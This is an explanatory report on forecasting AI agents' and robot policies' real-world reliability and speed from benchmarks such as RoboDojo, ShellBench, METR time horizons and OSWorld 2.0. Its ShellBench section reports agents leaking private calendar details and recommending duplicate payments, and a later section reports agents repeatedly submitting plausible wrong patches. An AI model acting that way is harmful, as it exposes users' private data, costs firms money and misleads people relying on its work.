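The MMRV is 3.2 points, which is large given that the ten policies averaged only 3.7% success on real robots. The largest errors all involve InternVLA-A1, which ranked eighth in simulation and second on real robots. It succeeded in 13 of its 180 real trials, and 11 of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. With only 18 real tasks, doing well on those two was enough to move it up six places.

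Chen and colleagues describe the two rankings as only partially aligned and warn against reading them as a test of direct transfer, since the tasks don't match. That warning is reasonable when judging the simulator, but a buyer's tasks won't match the benchmark's either, so the moderate correlation, with its very wide range, is probably the more relevant result for forecasting.

Simulated success rates averaged 2.8%, slightly below the real 3.7%, and expert human operators succeeded in 76% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones. So no fixed reduction converts simulated rates into real ones, because simulated rates can be too high or too low depending on which tasks each test contains.

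Changing the scene can matter just as much within simulation. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the policy with the best average simulated score in July, scored 21.98 on one group of tasks in the standard setting but 1.57 when the lighting, background, clutter and objects varied. A firm whose workplace looks different from the training scenes should worry about this at least as much as about friction.

RoboArena (Atreya et al., 2025) compares robot policies on real tasks instead of in a simulator. People at several institutions run two policies on the same task and judge which did better. The results rank the policies across many real scenes but don't give their success rates.

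### A jump that coding scores did not predict

Most companies have far more evidence about how well a model codes than about how well it controls robots, so it would be useful if coding results predicted robotics results. Claude Fable 5.2 is a test case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) lists robotics evaluations among the areas of substantial progress. Hindustan Times reports simulated RoboDojo scores for Fable 5.2 and two earlier models. FrontierSWE v2 is the coding benchmark from the previous section, and AA-Robotics-Sim is Artificial Analysis's humanoid test.

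| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | RoboDojo (simulated arms) | AA-Robotics-Sim (simulated humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 64.9% | 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 29.8% | 46.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 27.6% | 29.1 |

The three models rank in the same order on coding and RoboDojo, but the coding gaps barely predict the RoboDojo gaps. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 9.2 points on coding and 2.2 on RoboDojo. Fable 5.2 led Astra by 4.4 points on coding and 35.1 on RoboDojo. A straight line through the two older models would have forecast 31% for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, less than half its reported score.

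The Remote Labor Index would have given a better forecast. The two older models scored about 1.5 times as high on RoboDojo as on that index. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, so the same ratio gives a forecast of about 62% on RoboDojo. One possible reason is that freelance projects, like physical tasks, involve images, 3D objects and many steps that all have to go right. But this pattern covers only three models and was found after the fact. Fable 5.2's two scores also came out at about the same time, so nobody could have used one to forecast the other.

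It also matters which tasks a model's score comes from. Understanding Robots examined Astra's RoboDojo results in the autumn and found that Astra did very well on tasks that need reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but badly on precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot policies had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Astra briefly led the leaderboard because enough of the tasks rewarded reasoning. RoboDojo also gives its five categories equal weight although they differ in size, so each of the 6 memory tasks counts twice as much as each of the 12 generalisation tasks. For a factory that needs tubes inserted, the precision category is a better guide than the average.

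The lead depends on the test. On the humanoid benchmark, Fable 5.2 led Astra by 11 points rather than 35, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than both, at 71.0.

Hindustan Times calls the 64.9% a score, while Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* calls it a success rate. RoboDojo publishes both, and the score includes partial credit. Expert human operators scored 80.4 and had a success rate of 76.0%, so Fable 5.2 is below them on either reading. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, Anthropic says the rival general-purpose models ran on the same harness, which makes the comparison among the three fairer. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 beat most systems built to control robots, which implies that at least one did better.

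Most importantly for forecasting, this result comes from simulation. A forecaster can't use the ten policies in the July comparison to convert it into a success rate on real arms, because none of them succeeded in more than 7% of simulated trials. Anthropic's video of real-looking successes, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, doesn't give a rate either, because it may leave out failures.

### Written knowledge and work by hand

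AI can also affect physical work by advising the person who does it. Because models score well on written biology tests, a forecaster might expect them to help beginners do better in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with a randomised trial.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025 and one that could use only the internet. Both groups attempted the same laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group each participant was in.

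The main measure was the share of people who completed the whole core sequence. It was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.759). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

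The result rules out a very large benefit from those models for these novices, but they may have had a smaller benefit that would still be useful. Only nine people completed the whole sequence, four with AI and five without, so the main measure had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 summarizes the findings better, and is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

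High written scores therefore did not lead to clearly better results in the lab. They could still have some predictive value, since the trial compared people with and without AI access, not models with different written scores. Researchers could test this by giving several groups different models and checking whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better lab work. No published trial appears to have done this or repeated the original with 2026 models, so a forecast for a current model should have a wider range than the 2025 one.

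Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) had a more positive result. Eight Anthropic researchers without robotics expertise, split at random into two teams, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude completed more tasks, in about half the time. Two teams are too few to separate Claude's effect from differences between the people, but the contrast with the biology trial is plausible. Programming a robot dog is largely computer work, so the model could do much of it directly. In the biology trial, it could only advise the novices, who had to do the laboratory work by hand.

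### The numbers a physical forecast needs

ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in Austin in November 2026, says that benchmark scores had risen since the previous year but that a non-expert would hardly notice the progress. One reason for the difference is that a robot can improve its success rate a good deal and still need a person nearby. A forecast of physical work therefore needs at least four numbers:

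- Success per attempt, from real trials on the actual task, without a careful reset between them.
- Cycle time, from the start of one attempt to the start of the next.
- Interventions per hour, which is how often someone has to stop, reset or take over from the robot. The forecaster should decide beforehand whether a remote correction counts.
- The cost of a failure, including damaged goods and the time of the person who clears up.

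Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse wants a robotic arm to pack one product into boxes, and the vendor reports 95% success in simulation. The warehouse runs 100 real trials and the arm succeeds in 85, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 76% to 91%. Each attempt takes two minutes. After 60% of failures the arm can try again right away, and after the other 40% it waits three minutes while a person clears up.

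If p is the success rate, an average attempt takes 2 + (1 − p) × 0.4 × 3 minutes, including waiting time. At 85% that is 2.18 minutes, so the arm makes 27.5 attempts an hour and packs 23.4 boxes. A person has to intervene after 6% of attempts, or 1.7 times an hour. If labour costs $30 an hour and one intervention in ten involves a broken $50 product, each intervention costs $6.50 on average.

| Success per attempt | Boxes per hour | Interventions per hour | Intervention cost per box |
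|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (simulation) | 27.7 | 0.6 | $0.14 |
| 91% (top of the range) | 25.9 | 1.0 | $0.26 |
| 85% (real trials) | 23.4 | 1.7 | $0.46 |
| 76% (bottom of the range) | 19.9 | 2.5 | $0.82 |

Using the measured success rate of 85% instead of the simulated 95% reduces output by only about 15%, but it nearly triples the interventions, because the failure rate rises from 5% to 15%. If the warehouse buys ten arms, clearing up after failures takes about 17 minutes of someone's time per hour at 95% success and 50 minutes at 85%. At 76% it takes 76 minutes, so one person can't keep up. Even at 85%, some arms would have to wait while that person was busy with another, and the table doesn't include that waiting time.

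After 100 trials, the warehouse still can't tell whether it needs one supervisor or two. More trials would narrow the range, but the warehouse should spread them over several weeks, because an afternoon of testing won't show what happens when the gripper wears down or the supplier changes the packaging.

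## Estimating reliability over repeated and longer tasks

The warehouse arm packs the same product all day, so a single success rate describes it fairly well. An office agent gets a different task every time, and its average pass rate doesn't show how reliable it is on any one task, as with agents A and B in the opening section. Forecasting an agent's reliability on a particular task requires running that task several times.

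### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Suppose an agent tries each task three times, and its chance of succeeding on task i is pᵢ on every attempt. Three measures summarise the results:

- Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Its expected value is the average of pᵢ over the tasks.
- Pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one success in three, or the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)³.
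- Pass³ is the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed, or the average of pᵢ³.

Leaderboards usually report Pass@1. Pass@3 matters to someone who can easily recognise a good result and retry after a bad one, while Pass³ matters more if the agent works without supervision.

The three measures are equal for an agent like A, which always gets the same result on a given task, and furthest apart for one like B, which has the same chance of success on every task. Real agents fall between these extremes, and comparing the three measures shows where.

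### What three attempts showed on ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) reported all three measures for 100 everyday tasks that people give to AI assistants. They started from about 10.5 million requests that users had agreed to share, grouped similar requests, and had developers build a realistic workspace for each task. The typical request is 43 words long, but the agent has to find what it needs among a median of 188 files, some of them out of date. Four people besides the developer reviewed every task.

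In November 2026, twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness pairs and 53,100 runs. An AI judge graded 90 of the tasks against lists of correctness and safety criteria, and code tests graded the other ten. On the judged tasks, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

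GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, scoring 62.5% on Pass@1, 75.1% on Pass@3 and 48.8% on Pass³. If it had a 62.5% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, Pass@3 would be about 95% (1 − 0.375³) and Pass³ about 24% (0.625³). Readers can use the three published rates to calculate how often Astra succeeded exactly once and exactly twice in three attempts.

| Successes in three attempts | Equal tasks, independent attempts | Astra on ShellBench |
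|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 48.8% |

Astra got the same result all three times on nearly three quarters of tasks, compared with about 30% if its runs were independent. Its failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, which makes retrying much less useful than it would be with independent runs. Out of 100 tasks, Astra finishes 62.5 on the first attempt, another 8.8 on the second and 3.8 on the third. The second attempt thus succeeds on about 23% of the tasks that need it, and the third on about 13%. After Astra succeeds at a task, it has about an 86% chance of succeeding on the next run of that task.

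Those figures are for blind retries, where the agent starts again with the same request and no feedback. Feedback could work much better if the fault is simple. One task was to choose a restaurant that suited four people's travel, budgets and diets, and to name the files behind the decision. In 531 attempts across all the models, the agent chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. In 331 attempts, it failed solely because it did not name the required files. A user could fix most of those answers with one sentence of feedback.

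The clustering comes partly from strict criteria. When Koc and colleagues rescored the results without the criteria on naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's Pass@1 rose to 74.7%. A forecaster should use the set of criteria that matches what the user cares about.

The agent with the highest pass rate is not always the most dependable. Claude Fable 5.2 in the Claude Code harness passed 63.0% of single attempts, against 60.0% for Gemini 4 Carbon in OpenClaw, but Gemini had the higher Pass³, at 48.3% against 44.7%. These gaps are small for a 100-task benchmark, but they show why someone who needs an agent to work unattended should check Pass³.

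### Safety failures, harnesses and the AI judge

An agent can also finish the task but do something harmful along the way, such as mentioning a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic. Across ShellBench, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. The rate was 9.4% for Astra and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the worst model on this measure. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. A forecast based only on correctness would count those runs as successes.

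These failures vary in seriousness. On a freight task, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost a firm money. On another task, 422 of 531 runs failed a criterion about keeping a child's school pickup covered, but an answer could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Some runs failed every criterion because they left no files. Excluding those runs lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

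Safety failures also cluster, with 10 of the 362 safety criteria in the judge's results accounting for 39% of them. A firm that tests its own tasks may therefore find that a few account for most of the failures, and can keep a person in charge of those.

The choice of harness had little effect on the average pass rate. Averages for the five harnesses ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw, while averages for the models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, but this conflict of interest matters little for the ranking because its harness scored only 0.01 points higher than the next one, Pi.

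However, harness averages are a poor guide to any one product, because the harness can matter a great deal for a single model. Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Its Pass³ scores were 52.7% and 37.7%, so the gap grew from 10 points on one attempt to 15 on three. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the twelve models under test. People checked a sample of its decisions on individual criteria by grading them without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 89.9% of 278 decisions. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, which suggests it is somewhat too harsh. For safety criteria, they confirmed only 10 of 17 fails. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it gives reason to doubt that every reported safety failure is real.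 Nobody independently graded whole submissions, where one wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail the attempt.

In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. This noise makes an agent look less consistent than it is, because equally good work can pass one time and fail the next. A judge that repeats the same mistake has the opposite effect, making failures look more clustered. Koc and colleagues' checks don't show which effect is larger, so Astra's true Pass³ could be above or below 48.8%.

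### Success over a chain of steps

A long task is demanding for much the same reason as a repeated one, because the agent needs many successes in a row. Suppose a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. The chance of getting through the first two steps is p × p, the chance of getting through three is p³, and the chance of finishing the whole task is

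P = pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Solving the formula for the per-step success rate gives p = P^(1/n). To finish a 50-step task 90% of the time, an agent has to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

The weakest assumption behind pⁿ is that one failed step ruins the task. A programming agent that writes a faulty line often sees an error message and corrects the line. If it repairs a share r of its failed steps, the success rate per step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). If p is 95% and r is 80%, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. A forecast from pⁿ will therefore be too low for work where errors are easy to notice and undo. It fits better for work with errors that are hard to notice or undo, such as sending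 an email to the wrong person.

### The half-life of an agent

Few real tasks come with a list of steps, so it would be easier to estimate reliability from their length. Ord (2025) did this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using METR's data on how models perform on tasks of different lengths. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work (a constant hazard rate). The minutes are those a skilled human would need, which may be quite different from the agent's running time.

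Each minute then acts as one step in the chain, so the chance of completing a task of t minutes is pᵗ. If H is the length at which that chance is one half, the formula becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

H is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, and equals METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day one.

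The model also converts the half-life H, which is the 50% time horizon, into horizons for other success rates. The horizon for a required success rate q is H × ln q / ln 0.5, which is 32% of the half-life for q = 80%, 15% for 90% and 1.4% for 99%.

Ord did not claim that the failure rate is exactly constant, and people's results on the same tasks did not fit a constant rate. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant rate would predict a much lower figure. They may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. The data also combine people of different ability, and the stronger ones would keep the average up on long tasks even if each person failed at a constant rate.

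### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at both 50% and 80% success. In METR's original results, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That paper found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so raising it from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks.

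The half-life model predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, slightly above the measured 15 minutes. Differences between tasks could explain the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at every task length an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It then succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 45 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. The ratio between those two lengths is 4.5, compared with 3.1 for a single half-life. On three-hour tasks the agent still succeeds 30% of the time, whereas a single half-life of 45 minutes would predict 6%.

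In that example the hazard rate is constant within every task, but a curve fitted to all the tasks would show it falling with length, because nearly all the long tasks the agent finishes come from the easier half. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found a falling rate for every model. Agents might become less likely to fail once they are past the early stages of a task, but a mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the same curve.

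*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no such curve can settle the question and shows how repeated runs can help. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, succeeding at a 15-minute task four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once at an hour-long task of the same kind. An agent's 50% horizon should then be four times the length at which it gets four successes in a row half the time, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites a calculation from METR's data that puts the ratio at only about 2.3 to 2.4. Repeating a task therefore seems to reduce an agent's chance of success less than lengthening it does, which suggests that the hazard rate rises with task length.

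Zhao's estimates for dozens of models show no clear case of a falling failure rate, and those for the five leading models in METR's older data point to a rising one. In the newer data, the result disappears if the analysis keeps only tasks that METR timed people on, so it may depend on how the human times were obtained. The result also assumes that runs are independent once the task is given and that difficulty is spread in the same way at every task length. An apparent rise could also mean that hour-long tasks are more than four times as hard for an agent as 15-minute ones, with no change in how it fails within a task. Zhao is the preprint's only author and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that he checked it himself.

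A forecaster can still use the measured horizons without knowing which explanation is right. The published 80% horizon is better than one converted from the 50% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons should come from the same edition of METR's data, since METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January. Nobody has a good estimate of the 99% horizon. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. For work that needs 99% success, the forecaster has to test the actual task many times.

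### Agents that fail confidently and consistently

Repeated runs show whether an agent is consistent, but an agent can be consistently wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the plain mini-SWE-agent harness. Mehta compared how often a model submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five submissions and no passes |
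|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures, where nothing crashes and the agent always submits a plausible but wrong patch. These cases account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. A manager who checked only whether the agent finished would think GPT-5 never failed. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often submitted nothing.

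According to Mehta, an agent in this situation repeats the same misreading of the bug. Its five wrong patches resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did. That comparison is weak, because any two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same part of the code. Faulty tests may also explain some of the failures. OpenAI's audit found many tests in this benchmark that reject correct work, and Mehta's tasks included eight that no model solved on any run.

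Even so, the results suggest that agreement between runs is not a reliable check. If a firm runs an agent five times and accepts the most common answer, it will accept a mistake that the agent keeps repeating. A different model may catch the mistake, since on 16 tasks only one of the four models failed silently, but on seven tasks at least three did. Tests that the agent didn't write, or review by a person who knows the intended result, are safer checks.

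Prompting did not solve the problem. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug before editing raised its pass rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first lowered it slightly to 44.0%. Mehta also gave the models bug reports for code that was already fixed, and they edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

These mistakes may be harder to see in newer models' work. The Decoder reports that on AA-Briefcase, the benchmark that imitates long office projects, weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details spread over several sources. A reviewer can spot an unusable file in seconds but would have to read the same sources to find a missing detail.

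### How many times to run each task

To estimate an average pass rate, a forecaster gains more from new tasks than from repeated runs, since runs of the same task tend to agree. With m tasks and k runs of each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√( p(1 − p)/m × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) ),

where p is the average pass rate and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. A correlation of 0 means that runs are independent, and 1 means that they always agree. Astra's results on ShellBench imply a ρ of about 0.63, which gives these 95% margins:

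| Design | Total runs | Margin on a 62.5% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | ±9.5 points |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 300 | ±8.2 points |
| 100 tasks, eight runs each | 800 | ±7.8 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | ±5.5 points |

The margins treat the tasks as a random sample of the work in the forecast.

Finding out which tasks an agent does dependably requires repeated runs. ShellBench used three runs and Mehta five, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran each model about eight times per task. That is enough to sort tasks into those an agent usually does and those it usually fails, but too few to establish high reliability. An agent with only a 37% chance of success would succeed in all three of three runs about one time in 20. By the same one-in-20 standard, eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of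 69%. Showing that the rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes without a failure, and 99% takes 299.

Suppose a firm wants an agent to enter the day's supplier invoices every working day, and the agent gets 19 of 20 test days right. The observed success rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. Over 250 working days, that means 2 to 59 days with errors. If the agent gets 95 of 100 test days right, the interval narrows to between 89% and 98%, or 5 to 28 days with errors a year. The test days should cover many suppliers and months. A hundred runs on the same day's invoices would show how consistently the agent handles that batch, but not whether it always misreads the format of a supplier missing from the batch.

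## Estimating how long the work will take

A firm that gives its invoices to an agent also needs to know whether they will be ready by the end of the day. That depends on how long the agent runs, how long its work waits for somebody to check it, and how much of the work has to be redone.

Suppose the agent takes n steps on a job. On each step the model needs a time d to choose an action, and the software needs a time u to carry it out. The result then waits for a time w before a person looks at it, and she spends a time c checking it. If the average job goes through R rounds before she accepts it, the expected time from handover to acceptance is

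T = R × (n × (d + u) + w + c).

The factor R accounts for rework. If every round had the same chance p of acceptance, R would be 1/p. Maintainers in METR's study accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so R would be about 2.6 if feedback never improved the odds. Repairs often take less time than a first attempt, so a firm that has timed them should enter them separately.

This example uses the monthly closing from the opening section, with invented numbers. The agent takes 120 steps, and each step takes the model 12 seconds and the accounting software 3 seconds, so a run lasts 30 minutes. The accountant has other closings to check, so opens this one two hours later and spends 30 minutes on it. Half of the closings pass the first time and the other half after one repair, so R is 1.5.

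| Change | Minutes per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 1.5 | 270 minutes |
| Model twice as fast | 168 | 1.5 | 252 minutes |
| Model takes no time at all | 156 | 1.5 | 234 minutes |
| Only one closing in five needs a repair | 180 | 1.2 | 216 minutes |
| Accountant opens the result after 30 minutes | 90 | 1.5 | 135 minutes |

Doubling the model's speed would save 18 minutes out of four and a half hours, or about 7%. A more accurate model at the original speed would save three times as much, and a less busy accountant would halve the total time.

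T is an average of four and a half hours, but in this example half of the closings take three hours and half take six. The bookkeeping question is about the median, which would be three hours if slightly more than half of the closings passed the first time and six hours if slightly fewer did. A forecaster who needs a median should therefore work out the range of possible times before summarising them. T also differs from the accountant's own working time, which is 45 minutes per closing.

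### The ceiling on speeding up one part

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that can use them. The same argument applies to any job with several parts. If a share f of the job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

S can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large k gets. In the bookkeeping example, the model's thinking takes 24 of the 180 minutes in each round, so f is 13% and the limit is 1.15.

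| Share of the job that speeds up | 2 times faster | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Software development may be near the 30% row. A blog post by Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. Dubach says doubling the speed of that part would give a 15% to 25% improvement overall. Amdahl's law gives a little less, 14% to 21%.

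The law assumes that the other parts of the job take the same time as before, but agents can lengthen or shorten them. Suppose coding is 30% of a job and becomes three times faster, which cuts the total time by 20%. If the agent's code is harder to review and the other 70% of the job takes 30% longer, the whole gain disappears. An agent that also does some of the reviewing raises f, which raises the ceiling on the speedup.

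### Where an agent's running time goes

Running time matters most when nobody checks each result or when someone is waiting for it. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of short jobs on a desktop computer. Calls to large models, which planned each action and reviewed the agent's own moves, took 87% of the time for an agent called S2 and 97% for one called GTA1. Clicking, typing and taking screenshots took about 3% for S2 and 1% for GTA1. For agents like these, a model twice as fast would nearly halve the running time, but a coding agent that spends most of an hour waiting for a test suite would gain much less.

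Total time also grows faster than the number of steps, because these agents sent the model the whole task history at each step. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If the first step takes 10 seconds and each later step takes 0.4 seconds longer than the last, 50 steps take about 17 minutes and 100 steps take about 50 minutes. Multiplying the average time of the first few steps by the number of steps will greatly underestimate the total, unless the harness keeps the history short.

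Agents also take more steps than they need. Abhyankar and her colleagues worked out the shortest sensible path through all 369 OSWorld tasks and found that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps. The gap looks smaller in *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software, likely in part because it compares agents with people, who also take unnecessary steps. Agents there took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

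One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person under 30 seconds. Extra steps alone can't explain a run more than 24 times as long, so each step must also have been much slower than a person's. These agents used models from 2025, so their times are out of date, but the method of splitting a run into stages still works for current agents.

### Long computer tasks on OSWorld 2.0

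XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent files an expense claim on an old company website. It has to follow the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account with bank charges, copy employee details from an earlier report and respond to a new email that arrives while it is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask a simulated user before submitting. Automated graders then check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

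When OSWorld 2.0 launched in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 72.6% on the benchmark, but the two numbers measure different things.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| What earns points | Whole tasks only | Each part of a task |
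| Tasks | All 108 | Those that work without internet access |
| Version of the benchmark | 24 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 |

With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% in June, so most of the 52-point gap comes from the difference in scoring. The 54.8% and 72.6% scores still aren't comparable, because the tasks and the version differ. The fairest comparison in OpenAI's announcement is with Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same subset. The announcement gives no full-completion rate for Astra, and the partial score isn't enough to work it out. In June, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores (49.5% and 48.9%) but completed 13.0% and 18.2% of the tasks.

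OpenAI also reports that Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. OpenAI bases these times on "latency simulations" but doesn't explain how the simulations worked, claim that anyone timed the runs, or separate the effect of fewer steps from that of faster ones. The reduction is plausible, but the figures are a developer's estimates of running time on tasks that the agent often left unfinished. They don't include the time someone would need to find and complete the missing parts.

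If the accountant's two-hour wait and 30-minute check followed such a run, cutting the run from 75 to 40 minutes would shorten a round from 225 minutes to 190, or by 16%. Forecasters also need to match OpenAI's other speed claims to the right parts of the formula. Astra finished website tasks on Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, but that figure includes an update to OpenAI's harness. The optional Fast mode processes requests up to twice as fast at twice the price, which shortens only d.

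The harness can change n considerably. When XLANG Lab let Opus 4.8 send several actions at once, the number of model calls per task fell from 190 to 103, while the number of actions rose from 190 to 482. The test setup paused for three seconds after each action. If that applied to every action in a batch, the pauses alone took 24 minutes per task, which a faster model would not have reduced.

The time a person needs for a task gives some guidance to how long an agent will take. The agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 21% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes, and on none of those that take over two hours. The agents also failed more often on long tasks, unlike on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Still, 44% of the tasks under 30 minutes were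 hard for the agents.

Some of those short tasks were hard because the agents were slow. In a travel-booking task, the agent must close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. By the time the model had processed a screenshot and chosen where to click, the close button had moved. Whether the agent finishes such a task depends on its speed, so a forecaster can't estimate the pass rate and the running time separately.

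### METR's studies of developers

Most developers use agents as assistants, so forecasters want to know how much sooner the developer finishes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI.

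Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would spend about 71 minutes and think they had spent 48.

The trial is good evidence that the AI tools of February to June 2025 slowed down these experts on code they knew well. It is weak evidence about how current tools affect speed, or about work on unfamiliar code. The finding about beliefs should last longer, because better models don't obviously make people better at estimating how long they would have taken without them.

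METR began a second trial in August 2025 and explained in February 2026 why the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both ranges include no effect.

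The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time. AI cuts his total from 38 hours to about 19, but if he holds back the 20-hour task, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

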